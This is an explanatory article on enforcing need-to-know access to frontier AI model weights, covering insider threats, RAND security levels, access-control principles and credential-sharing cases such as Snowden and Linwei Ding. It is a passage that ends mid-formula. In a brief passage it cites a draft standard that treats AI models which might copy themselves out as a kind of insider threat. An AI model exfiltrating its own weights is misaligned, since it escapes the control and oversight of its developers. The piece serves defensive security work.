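# Technical enforcement of need-to-know access to frontier AI model weights

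## What model weights are and which insiders can reach them

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. Most of its value is in its weights, the numbers learned in training, which are stored in a set of files. Anyone who copies these files can run the model on other machines without the filters, monitoring and account bans that the developer applies to its customers.

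Developers therefore try to limit access to the weight files, and the limits have to cover their own people. Under the need-to-know rule, a person gets access only if their current task is impossible without it, whatever their rank or vetting. Technical enforcement means building systems that block attempts to break the rule. The rule applies to insiders, meaning everyone with legitimate access to some of the developer's systems or buildings: employees, contractors, staff of the companies that host the machines, and AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision).

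### What a thief gets, and what a thief still needs

A language model converts text into numbers and runs them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The model's architecture determines the operations and their order. The weights are the values used in those operations, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the output is good. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organization RAND put the size of a frontier model's files in the terabytes and expected them to grow.

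Model weights are expensive to produce. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, on top of the data and research. Someone who steals the weights avoids those expenses but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Running the model also requires buying or renting enough accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models, to hold terabytes of weights in memory at once. The thief needs the model's architecture too, but RAND considered it harder to keep secret than the weights and thought a thief might work it out from the structure of the files.

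Developers have mostly practical reasons to guard weights so closely, even though the ideas behind them are also worth stealing. Need-to-know access might work for weights, but it probably wouldn't for ideas. Many engineers need to know a model's architecture, and it is small enough for one of them to memorize. A later RAND report on protecting research know-how likewise contrasts know-how, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people, with weights, which a developer can gather in a few places and guard there. Weights are also bulky, so a copy in transit is easier to notice or block, and most work with a model never requires reading the numbers themselves.

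Once a copy of the weights leaks, the developer cannot get it back. The original files stay in place, so the theft may go unnoticed, and the copy runs without contacting the developer. Developers also lose control of "open-weight" models, whose weights they publish on purpose. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that anyone who holds the weights can alter or remove a model's safety behaviour, and two other companies that studied tampering with such models say, "The original developer cannot control every copy or subsequent modification." The same is true of a stolen model, though its developer did not choose to release it. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, and cited press reports about a language model from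 Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

### One set of weights, from training to use

During a training run, thousands of accelerators in one or more data centres each hold part of the weights in memory and update it continually. The training software periodically saves all the weights to storage as a checkpoint, so that a crash doesn't erase weeks of work, and a single run can leave many checkpoints. Researchers launch the run and write the code that reads and saves the weights. Infrastructure administrators maintain the machines, and on an ordinary system they can read anything on the disk. On-call engineers, who restart runs that fail at any hour, also tend to have broad access rights, because nobody can predict what will break.

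Copies of the weights multiply after training ends. Some researchers train the model further for particular purposes (fine-tuning), and others study what the numbers inside it do (interpretability). Outside evaluators test it for dangerous abilities before release. Many of them need only the model's answers, but some tests require more access. Employees also start using the model for their own work. RAND distinguished five settings where developers must protect weights: training, research on trained models, internal use, service to the public over the internet, and installation at another organization that runs the model itself. Each setting can have its own copies and administrators. A forgotten, poorly guarded copy undermines the protection of all the others, and RAND listed such copies among the ways weights get out.

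Serving customers means putting the weights on many machines, often machines that a cloud company owns. That company's administrators control the computers on which the model runs, and its technicians can open the racks. The US standards agency NIST published a draft on the security of AI data centres in 2026 (SP 800-239), and according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* it makes security in shared facilities a joint responsibility of the operators, the tenants and the owners of the models, with more weight on the operators. With installation at a customer's site the developer's grip is weaker still. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes the default there: once the weights leave the developer's own data centre, the developer has no technical means of enforcing the contract. (The article covers the launch of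 a product meant to fix this, so the vendor had every reason to draw the problem starkly.)

The weights are finally loaded into the accelerator's memory. Encryption can protect them on a disk or a cable, but the chip has to compute with the decrypted values. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls the compute cores attractive targets for physical attack for this reason. RAND pointed out that cleaners and maintenance crews also have enough access to be useful to an attacker, as long as their work takes them into a room with a device that can reach the sensitive data.

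AI agents can work at nearly all of these stages. An agent that writes training code or repairs a server has whatever access its operator gave it. Thiergart and colleagues classify models that might try to copy themselves out as a distinct kind of insider threat.

Many people and programs can access the machines that hold the weights, but very few of them need to read the weights themselves. A researcher who wants to know how the model answers a question needs only the answer, and an administrator needs only to keep the server running. Their access to the weight files is mostly a by-product of how computers ordinarily work.

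### Four ways an insider becomes a problem

People most often picture the insider as an employee who deliberately steals the weights for money, out of anger or on principle. RAND's example is a disgruntled employee. The thief may also be someone whom a rival or a foreign intelligence service steered into the job, and RAND included "candidate placement" in its list of attack methods.

Other insiders act under someone else's influence. RAND's list includes both bribery and extortion. These cases are difficult for a developer because the person may have been honest at the time of the background check and may take part in the theft only reluctantly.

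Insiders with no motive to steal weights can still expose them through carelessness. An engineer might copy a checkpoint somewhere convenient and forget it, or plug in a USB stick found in a car park. RAND cited the breach of LastPass, a password manager company, in which the attackers began by exploiting a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. A fix for that flaw had been available for more than two years.

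An outsider can also get in by using an insider's account. The intruders who stole tens of millions of background-check records from the US Office of Personnel Management got in with a credential stolen from a subcontractor. Nobody at the agency had to do anything wrong, because the login appeared to come from a contractor at work.

All four can look the same to a storage server, as a valid account requesting a file. Training helps prevent carelessness but not theft, and vetting may catch a thief but doesn't help against a stolen password. Limiting what the account can do works in every case because it doesn't depend on the reason for the request. RAND made part of this argument, noting that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who impersonate them.

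### Authentication, authorization and the lock on the door

Authentication is establishing who someone is, and authorization is deciding what they may do. At a hotel, the clerk authenticates a guest by checking their passport, then authorizes them by issuing a card that opens room 412 until noon on Thursday. The passport and the card are credentials, which are things people present as proof.

A hotel can try to keep guests out of each other's rooms by posting a notice in the lobby or by fitting locks that open only with the matching card. The notice is a written rule, so it stops only guests who read it and choose to follow it. The locks also stop guests who ignore the notice or go to the wrong door by mistake.

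An engineer authenticates by logging in with a password and a security key. The storage system then checks whether that account may read the requested checkpoint. A staff handbook may forbid copying checkpoints to laptops, but that rule depends on staff following it. A storage system that sends weights only to a fixed list of servers enforces the rule by blocking direct transfers to laptops.

Access controls can have flaws of their own. RAND's catalogue of real attacks includes a case in which researchers at the security firm F-Secure found a flaw in a hotel lock system and made themselves master keys. Even when the controls work, they can narrow what an authorized person is able to do, but they can't stop that person from misusing the access that remains.

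### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* introduced the scale that developers and governments now use to describe how well a model is protected. It draws on published sources and interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies, government security personnel and two specialists in insider threats.

*Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attackers by resources and skill into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. It lists 38 methods of getting at weights, including a method if there was evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. The experts rated each method's feasibility for each category of attacker from 1 to 5. Each security level is the protection needed to stop the matching category of attacker. A defence generally enters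 the scale at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the attack in question.

| Level | Whom the system can probably stop | RAND's examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts (OC2) | Individual professional hackers, capable groups on low-priority targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
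| SL4 | Most standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can mount over 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations of the top institutions (OC5) | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give priority |

RAND's threat model first includes insiders at SL3. RAND said that the SL2 threat model excludes them, and that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. It grouped insiders with crime syndicates because robust defence against either takes a similar investment, though the measures only partly overlap. SL3 is also the first level at which RAND's list includes enforcing security policies through code instead of relying on people to comply.

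Each attacker category includes everything the lower ones can do, so an intelligence service can also bribe an engineer, and it can support that engineer with tools that no disgruntled employee has. SL3 therefore covers insiders who act alone or for a criminal group, while insiders backed by a state fall under SL4 or SL5.

The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 on the scale require, but argued over details of SL3. They disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They came to agree that insiders are a major risk, but their estimates for bribery, extortion and similar methods varied widely. They also disagreed on how many people should have access to weights. Some insisted on the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

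The report is a poor guide to the state of security in 2026. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not currently possible, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that SL5 facilities for running trained models can now be built with proven technology, if the operator accepts fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls and a timetable of six to twelve months for SL3, the level at which insiders become part of the threat model. Both papers are proposals, and neither is evidence that any developer has reached the level it describes.

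### The draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from March 2026, tries to turn SL5, the top level of RAND's scale, into requirements. Its writers are Lisa Thiergart, Yoav Tzfati, Peter Wagstaff, Luis Cosio, Philip Reiner and a colleague credited only as "Guy". They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a project founded in March 2025 within the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology. The project aims to make SL5 available to frontier developers by 2028 or 2029. On its undated project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group judges that current best practice at frontier developers falls short of SL5, and that on the present path AI research will probably be automated before anyone reaches that level.

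The standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, is a preliminary draft. A web copy lists its latest update as June 4, 2026 and is still labeled version 0.1, and no version 0.2 appears to have followed by October. The standard covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and is written as additions to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. The acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, with a note that inclusion doesn't imply endorsement.

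Thiergart and colleagues plan for an adversary with state infrastructure, a budget of up to $1 billion, and the equivalent of a thousand people working for years with expertise years ahead of public knowledge. They mainly have in mind a developer close to fully automating AI research. They want to protect the weights of designated models, the related research and software, and the models' inputs and outputs from both theft and sabotage. They offer no specific measures yet against models that misbehave of their own accord, but they expect defences against states to address much of that threat too.

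Staff may be the weakest point in the draft's defenses against an adversary of that size. The draft describes private vetting as inherently limited and lists as an open question whether a company can screen its people well enough without government help.

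## Need-to-know as a rule that a machine can check

Vetting establishes whether a developer can trust someone, while need-to-know depends only on that person's present work.

### From the safe to the server

US secrecy rules distinguish "need for access" from "need-to-know." The presidential order *Access to Classified Information* (1995) defines "need for access" as a finding that an employee requires a level of classified information, such as Secret. It defines "need-to-know" as a finding, by someone who already holds the information, that another person requires a specific part of it. A Secret clearance therefore doesn't entitle anyone to read a given Secret document. *Executive Order 13526* (2009) kept this distinction. According to NIST's glossary entry *need-to-know*, which takes its wording from that order, the recipient must require "specific classified information" to carry out or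 help with an authorized government function.

The IT Law Wiki lists three conditions for access under the 2009 order: eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. It also lists people for whom an agency can waive the need to know, including former presidents and historical researchers. A strict need-to-know rule for weights allows no similar exceptions for founders and board members, though an AI company might be tempted to make them.

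The government's definition suits paper documents, because the person with the key to the safe can ask why a colleague wants a document before deciding whether to hand it over. A server sends a file to any account with the right permission, without anyone considering the reason for the request. To apply need-to-know to a server, someone has to decide in advance who needs access and record that decision in a form that software can compare with a request.

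In the 1970s, the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the access matrix, a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object (such as a file), and a list of permitted operations in each cell. For example, a cell might let an engineer delete a checkpoint but not read it. The matrix specifies who may do what to which file, but it doesn't record why a permission was granted or when it expires.

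*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, including least privilege, which is often confused with need-to-know. Least privilege means that every user and every program should have only the powers its job requires. These include powers such as deleting or altering a file, which reveal nothing about its contents. Need-to-know is roughly the part of least privilege that deals with learning what a file contains.

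David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, working for the US Air Force at the research organization MITRE, put military secrecy into mathematical form in the same decade. In their model every person and every file has a level L and a set of categories C, which stand for subjects such as submarines or satellites. A person p may read a file f only if

L(p) ≥ L(f) and C(f) ⊆ C(p).

To open a file, a person must have a clearance level at least as high as the file's and hold every category marked on it. An officer with a Top Secret clearance and the category "submarines" can't open a file marked "Secret, satellites". The categories are a rough version of need-to-know that a computer can check. A second rule stops anyone from copying what they read into a file with a lower label.

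A developer could give each model's weights their own category, but would then need a trusted program (a permitted interface) that releases the model's answers without releasing the weights. Saltzer and Schroeder described a system called ADEPT that automatically gave any output the highest classification of the data behind it. A model computes its answers from its weights, so under ADEPT's rule every answer would carry the same label as the weights, and no customer could read it. Categories are also too coarse for need-to-know. Someone given the "satellites" category for a project in March still has it in October, whatever they are working on by then.

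### A check on five things

Each grant of access to weights must be a record that specifies a person, an object, an operation, a task and a deadline. For example, a grant might let one named researcher measure the activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes while it runs) in layers 10 to 20 of one checkpoint, for one open work ticket, until six o'clock on Friday. The system allows a request only if the person, object and operation match a grant whose ticket is still open and whose deadline has not passed.

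The system denies any request that does not meet the stated conditions for access. Saltzer and Schroeder called this principle "fail-safe defaults". It makes mistakes easier to catch, because a person left off a list of permitted users by mistake complains within the hour, while nobody reports a name missing from a list of banned users, and that gap may stay open for years.

Software can confirm that an access ticket exists, that it belongs to the person asking and that somebody else approved it, but it can't check whether the work requires the access. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "prescript" for a rule that people must follow before they get access, which creates an occasion for human judgment about the need. The ticket is a prescript, and the software enforces a judgment that a person has already made. If a busy manager approves every ticket that reads "model debugging", the software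 will grant access for all of them, whether or not the work requires it.

Access grants need an end date because tasks end and people forget to revoke permissions. Engineers change teams and keep their old permissions, and after a few years the longest-serving staff can open almost anything. With an expiry date, access lapses unless someone renews it. RAND's measures for SL3 rule out persistent access and require permissions to be renewed periodically. The same problem arises when outside organizations test a model, and *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) names "access persistence" as one of seven categories of risk in such testing.

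An end date has little effect if the system checks it only once. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires checking every access to every object, and a university course page, *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, calls it the core of access control today. At one gigabyte per second, a one-terabyte file takes about 17 minutes to copy. A server that checks the end date before sending each block can stop the copy if access expires partway through, but one that checks only when the file is opened can't.

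Saltzer and Schroeder also noticed that if an owner withdraws permission while someone is using a file, letting them finish may be unacceptable, but stopping them at once may ruin their work. During a training run, a lapsed grant could halt thousands of accelerators. One way to avoid this is to give the training program its own grant, valid for the length of the run and only for that run's checkpoints, and to let the engineers' grants expire on a shorter schedule.

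None of this helps after a file has left the server. An expiry date can end someone's use of weights on the server, but not their use of a copy on their own disk. The choice of operation therefore matters more than any other part of the grant.

### The argument for enforcement

The case for building the rule into software, when a company could simply announce it, has three premises and a conclusion:

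1. A written rule restrains only the people who follow it.
2. Some of the people and accounts that can reach the weights won't follow it.
3. A mechanism can block a forbidden act whoever attempts it.
4. So a mechanism should decide whether the act goes ahead.

Written rules work only if people follow them, and not everyone does. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google employee who had been arrested on charges of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI information on behalf of China, according to a Reuters report that NDTV carried that November. Honest people also break rules by accident. RAND gives the example of millions of emails that went to addresses in Mali, whose domain is .ml, because the senders had left the "i" out of the US military's .mil. A mail server that blocks the .ml domain can stop such emails even when the sender doesn't notice the mistake.

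The claim about mechanisms is weaker than it looks. A mechanism can block only what its designers described. Saltzer and Schroeder also reported that every penetration exercise on a range of general-purpose systems had found ways to reach information without authorization. They explained that this is hard to fix because a secure system has to prevent all unauthorized use, and its designers would have to anticipate every possible threat to prove that it does.

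The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the three premises, even if all are granted. Saltzer and Schroeder accepted that contracts, ignorance or barbed wire can provide part of the protection, and companies protect many things with only a contract and the threat of dismissal. That works when the company can repair the damage or recover its losses. The argument therefore needs the further premise that stolen weights can't be taken back, so punishing the thief comes too late to help. This is why the case for technical enforcement is stronger for weights than for expense claims. The argument also needs the disruption from wrongly blocked work to be tolerable, which depends on how well the developer has matched permissions to jobs.

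The main objection is that somebody administers the mechanism, and an administrator who can edit the grants can give themselves one. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way that a user named O'Hara could access file X. To answer, one must check whether O'Hara is on the file's access list, whether O'Hara can change the list, whether O'Hara can change who may change the list, and so on. This chain always ends with a person, so on this view the company has merely moved its trust from the researchers to the administrators.

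The usual reply is that fewer people now have to be trusted, and that their actions are easier to monitor. Hundreds of researchers may use a model thousands of times a day, which makes one improper use hard to spot, but the access rules might change only a few times a week, so a reviewer can read every change.

This reply is right only if the company meets three conditions. Changing a grant must itself require a grant, with a named task and an approver. Administrators must not be able to erase the record of their changes. Nobody must be able to bypass these checks. RAND's SL3 measures call for at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code, and RAND warned that a "force submit" feature, or direct access to the underlying files, would make that approval worthless. Without these safeguards, the objection is correct, and the company may even be worse off, because an attacker now knows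 which few people to approach.

### What six jobs require

The table applies the rule to six roles at a developer. For each role, it lists a typical task and the smallest operation that would complete it.

| Role | Typical task | Smallest sufficient operation | Must the person read the weight files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining engineer | Restart a run that crashed | Order the training system to load a named checkpoint onto a named cluster; view logs and error curves | No, the training program reads them |
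| Interpretability researcher | Find which internal signals track a concept | Run measurements on one checkpoint and take out limited results | Rarely |
| On-call inference engineer | Repair a failing service at night | Restart servers, switch to an approved model version, view health data | No |
| Outside evaluator | Test for dangerous abilities before release | Send prompts to one checkpoint, sometimes with safeguards off | Rarely |
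| Data-centre technician | Replace a broken drive | Handle the hardware, with the data on it encrypted and no login | No |
| Chief executive | Decide whether to release a model | Read the test results; use the model as other staff do | No |

In nearly every row a program does the reading. The exceptions and awkward cases mostly come from the tools people use.

Interpretability research is the hardest case. RAND observed that popular software for debugging and interpretability research provides full weight access, so a researcher who needs only a few measurements ends up with the whole file. Some studies do examine the weights themselves, for instance to find structure in one layer. Even then, the researcher could send the analysis code to the machine that holds the weights and get back a summary, though this is slower and less pleasant than exploring the weights freely.

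When a program crashes, an on-call engineer often saves everything in its memory (a memory dump) to look for the fault. On a server running a model, that memory contains weights, so this routine repair step can create a new copy of them. A grant that covers "restart" and "view health data" but not memory dumps prevents this, though outages may last longer when the fault is hard to find.

Hurel and colleagues divide outside evaluators' access into black-box, which shows only the model's outputs; grey-box, which gives a limited view of its internal values; and white-box, which includes the weights, architecture and training data. Their framework draws on 39 experts and had Google's support. They argue that different evaluations require different levels of access, which is the need-to-know principle. An evaluator can use a model's answers to test whether it will explain how to make a weapon,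 but may want to inspect its internals to check whether it is concealing something. RAND's SL3 measures allow no third-party service access to the weights, so an evaluator doing the second kind of test would probably have to work on the developer's own systems.

The chief executive's row is a good test of whether a company means what it says about rank. Removing the chief executive's permission to read the files is easy, but Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara still applies, because the chief executive can tell an administrator to restore that permission. The rule holds only if the administrator's system would reject the grant because it isn't tied to a task, no matter who ordered it.

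### How many people

RAND's experts disagreed over whether weights can be secure unless the number of people authorized to access them falls to the low tens.

Giving fewer people access lowers the chance that one of them will steal the weights or lose control of their account. For a rough estimate, suppose each authorized person has a one in a thousand chance of doing either in a given year, and that these events are independent. With n people, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 63 percent for 1,000 people, 10 percent for 100, and 2 percent for 20. The one in a thousand figure is invented, and the independence is doubtful. An intelligence service chooses its targets, and if only 20 people have access, it can concentrate on those 20. Against a determined state, a smaller group therefore probably reduces the risk by less than these figures suggest.

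Opponents of the cut also have a point, since many researchers at a frontier developer work with trained models every day. RAND suggested that safer interfaces can ease much of the conflict, and its SL3 measures replace the single headcount limit with several, depending on the type of access. Up to 100 people may run any code on the weights through a channel that limits how much data comes out, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may copy them. There is no such cap on ordinary use, where people send the model text and get text back.

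The low tens do appear in RAND's measures, but only for copying. Much of the dispute seems to come from treating "access to the weights" as one thing. Some experts take it to mean being able to copy the file, so they reasonably want very few people to have it, while others have in mind a researcher running an experiment and reasonably want more. Both can be right once each grant specifies the operation it allows. The remaining dispute is whether the channel that serves the 100 keeps the weights from leaving, because if it doesn't, the advocates of the low tens are right.

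### How finely a company divides its secrets: OpenAI

The granularity of a need-to-know system is also important, meaning the size of the smallest unit of access it can grant separately. Reporting on OpenAI gives two examples of access controls that were too coarse, one that gave too many people access and another that may have excluded too many.

The November 2026 NDTV report describes a monorepo, a single shared repository, that held most of OpenAI's code. Five people familiar with the company's practices said anyone with access to the code could also see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor critical details of its models, such as the weights.

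If OpenAI's account is correct, the shared repository broke need-to-know for research ideas but not for weights. The repository could still matter for weight security, because RAND treats code that can access the weights, and any code or settings that affect the system's security, as sensitive in their own right. Someone who can read such code can look for weaknesses in it, and someone who can change it may be able to do much more. The report leaves open whether the shared repository held code of this kind.

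The sources told Reuters that the repository's density and complexity may have deterred some attackers in the past. In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, the company was relying partly on attackers' ignorance. AI agents can now search that much material quickly, so this protection has largely gone. According to the security firm Hacktron AI, three of its researchers used an Anthropic model in July 2026 to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached some internal systems, including the monorepo. OpenAI said it had thanked the researchers and taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. When access is coarse-grained, someone who steals one employee's account can see everything that is open to the whole company, even if that employee needed little of it.

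OpenAI restricted employees' access through "information tenting", the Financial Times reported in July 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *OpenAI is ramping up security*, employees could access only projects they were specifically cleared for, and those working on the o1 model could discuss it only with others who had access. OpenAI also kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection, which is a fail-safe default applied to networks. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that the policy walled off even senior staff from one another and frustrated some teams.

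A tent keeps a project secret by restricting who belongs to it, but membership alone doesn't limit what a member may do, for which task or for how long. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* quotes a complaint that one person familiar with the policies made to the Financial Times: "You either had everything or nothing." In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder used nearly the same words, "all-or-nothing", for systems that isolate users from one another and add a public library open to everybody. They ranked these below systems that control who may do what with each item. By these accounts, OpenAI had tents for some projects and something close to a public library for much of its code. Maginative reports that the company later refined its tenting but doesn't explain how.

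## Credential sharing and how to tie access to one person

Access is granted to a person, but a server identifies users only by the credential they present. It looks up the account that the credential belongs to and checks that account's grants. Suppose Ana, a researcher, is allowed to run measurements on a checkpoint until Friday, and her colleague Ben has no such grant. If Ben logs in with Ana's password, the server finds Ana's grant and lets him in, even though nobody has checked whether his work requires the access.

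The log is now wrong as well, because it records that Ana ran the measurements. An investigator who finds something odd will question Ana, who can plausibly answer that half the team knew her password. Ben's manager can't revoke his access either, because none was granted in his name, so Ben can keep using the account until Ana changes her password.

### How one person comes to use another's credential

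People lend their credentials willingly, usually as a favour. This makes lending awkward to prevent, because most login security assumes that the owner wants to keep other people out. A measure against lending has to work even when the owner wants to let someone else in.

Credentials can be stolen without any mistake by their owner. The Department of Justice prosecuted a man who, after leaving the company Vituity, used a privileged account to change a contractor's password and then worked under the contractor's name. He overwrote the data of about 90 percent of current and former employees, which cost the company at least $400,930. A stronger password would not have protected the contractor, since anyone who can reset a credential can take it over.

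Shared team accounts have no single owner. Six engineers may all know the password to an account called "oncall" and be entitled to use it, but the log can't show which of them used it. When one leaves, the other five have to learn a new password, so teams tend to put off changing it.

People also delegate to software. An engineer who wants a script to run overnight may give it her own access token, a string of data that a server accepts as proof of an earlier login. The script can then do everything she can, and no one can tell its actions from hers in the log. As with a training run, it is safer to give the program its own grant and record who started it. AI agents that work with staff credentials raise the same problem on a larger scale.

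### What Snowden's colleagues gave him

The best-known dispute over lent credentials concerns Edward Snowden, the contractor who gave journalists a large number of secret documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013. Reuters reported that November that he had used logins and passwords that colleagues at a base in Hawaii had "unwittingly" provided. According to ABC News' *Edward Snowden Denies 'Stealing' NSA Co-Workers' Passwords* (2014), an unidentified source told Reuters that Snowden may have persuaded 20 to 25 co-workers by saying he needed the passwords for his job as a systems administrator. Another source, according to a summary in the ABA Journal, spoke only of "a handful" of people whom investigators had identified, questioned and removed from their assignments.

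Snowden called the report "simply wrong" in an online question session in January 2014. He added, "I never stole any passwords, nor did I trick an army of co-workers" (DW, *Snowden live chat*).

The following month, the NSA gave Congress its own account in *Congressional Notification*, a memo from the agency's head of legislative affairs (Bauman, 2014). According to the memo, a civilian employee admitted to the FBI that he let Snowden use his digital certificate to reach classified information. The employee knew that the agency had denied Snowden this access. At Snowden's request, he also typed his password at Snowden's terminal. Snowden captured the password without his knowledge and used it to reach still more material. The employee did not know that Snowden planned to disclose anything. The NSA revoked his clearance, and he resigned in January 2014.

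The memo is better evidence than the Reuters report because it rests on an admission and describes a specific act, though the NSA had its own reasons to blame individuals. It confirms much less than Reuters reported. Bauman describes one colleague lending credentials and mentions a member of the military and a contractor who also lost their access, but doesn't say what those two did. The memo doesn't support a figure of 20 or more. It contradicts Snowden's claim that he never stole a password, if capturing one counts as stealing it. A House committee repeated the accusation in 2016, according to IBTimes UK's *Congressional report finds Edward Snowden did 'tremendous damage' to US*, and Snowden's lawyer called the committee's report dishonest.

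According to the NSA, a colleague lent Snowden some of his access, and Snowden then stole more. The colleague's password gave him no way to share only the access he was willing to lend.

### Linwei Ding and the borrowed badge

The case of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer convicted in January 2026, also involved a lent credential, though it played a smaller part in the theft than one might expect.

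Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres, and the job entitled him to confidential material about them. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) lists the controls around him. Google identified and authenticated every device before it could join the corporate network, and required two-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity besides the password. It also monitored certain transfers with a data loss prevention system and restricted the trade secrets in question to employees whose duties related to them. But Ding's lawyers argued that over 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

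According to the indictment, from May 2022 to May 2023 Ding copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal cloud account. He took more than 1,000 files this way. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, which announced the first charges in March 2024, alleged that converting the notes got the material past the data loss prevention system. Meanwhile, he became involved with one Chinese start-up and founded another without telling Google about either.

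Google first detected Ding's uploads in December 2023, when he uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. Google then cut off his network access, searched his past activity and found the earlier year of uploads.

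Google's investigators also watched camera footage from the entrance to Ding's building, which showed another employee scanning his badge on December 4, 6 and 8, while Ding was in China. The employee said Ding had asked for this to make it look as if Ding was at work. Bloomberg Government identifies the employee as one of Ding's former interns. Google had an automatic alert for an account that logged in from one place while its owner's badge opened a door in another, but according to the indictment, the camera footage revealed the badge sharing.

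The badge scans made Google's records show Ding in the wrong country and helped him hide his second career, but he did not use them to get the files. He copied those through his own account on his company laptop, and a login tied perfectly to him would have let him do the same. The case therefore supports binding badges to people, but it is poor evidence for binding logins.

A jury convicted former Google engineer Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he stole more than two thousand pages about Google's chips, the systems built on them and the software that runs them. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August 2026, finding too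 little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

The theft convictions stood, and on September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge thought the standard range of zero to six months too light. The sentence also included two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), though Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him, according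 to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

### Why hospital staff share passwords

Credential sharing can be common among staff who are not spies or thieves. In a four-question online survey for *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*, Hassidim, Korach and colleagues (2017) asked doctors in training, medical students and nurses whether they had ever obtained a colleague's password for the patient records system, how often, and why. Of 299 respondents, 220 (73.6 percent) had done so, including all 45 residents and 38 of the 66 nurses. Only 171 people estimated how often they had done it, and they averaged 4.75 times.

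Respondents borrowed passwords mostly to do their jobs. Students often had no account of their own, and interns' accounts didn't allow tasks that their supervisors expected of them.

The survey has weaknesses. Respondents chose whether to answer and reported their own conduct, and one password borrowed years ago counts the same as a daily habit. Hospitals also differ from AI developers, since a doctor who can't open a record may have a patient waiting. Still, the reasons respondents gave should worry anyone designing a need-to-know system, because such a system will sometimes grant too little access, and the quickest fix for the person who is stuck is a colleague's login. A developer that takes three days to approve a legitimate request should expect staff to lend their logins, so approving requests quickly improves security.

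### Building a login that stays with one person

A password is easy to share because it is only information. Ana can tell it to Ben and still have it. The remedies below replace it with things that are harder to share, and each remedy after the first addresses a weakness in the one before it.

The first step is to use a private key that cannot leave its hardware. A security key is a small device that Ana plugs into her laptop. When she registers it, its chip generates two linked numbers, a public key and a private key. The server stores the public key, while the private key stays in the chip, which has no command for reading it out. Ana doesn't know the private key, so she can't tell it to Ben. Such chips can have flaws. In 2024 the security firm NinjaLab showed that someone with laboratory equipment and a period of physical possession could clone some widely used security keys, though this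 is much harder than repeating a password.

The login itself is a challenge and a signature. The server sends a random number r, which it has never used before. Ana's device signs r together with the address a of the site she is visiting, using the private key sk:

σ = Sign(sk, r ‖ a)

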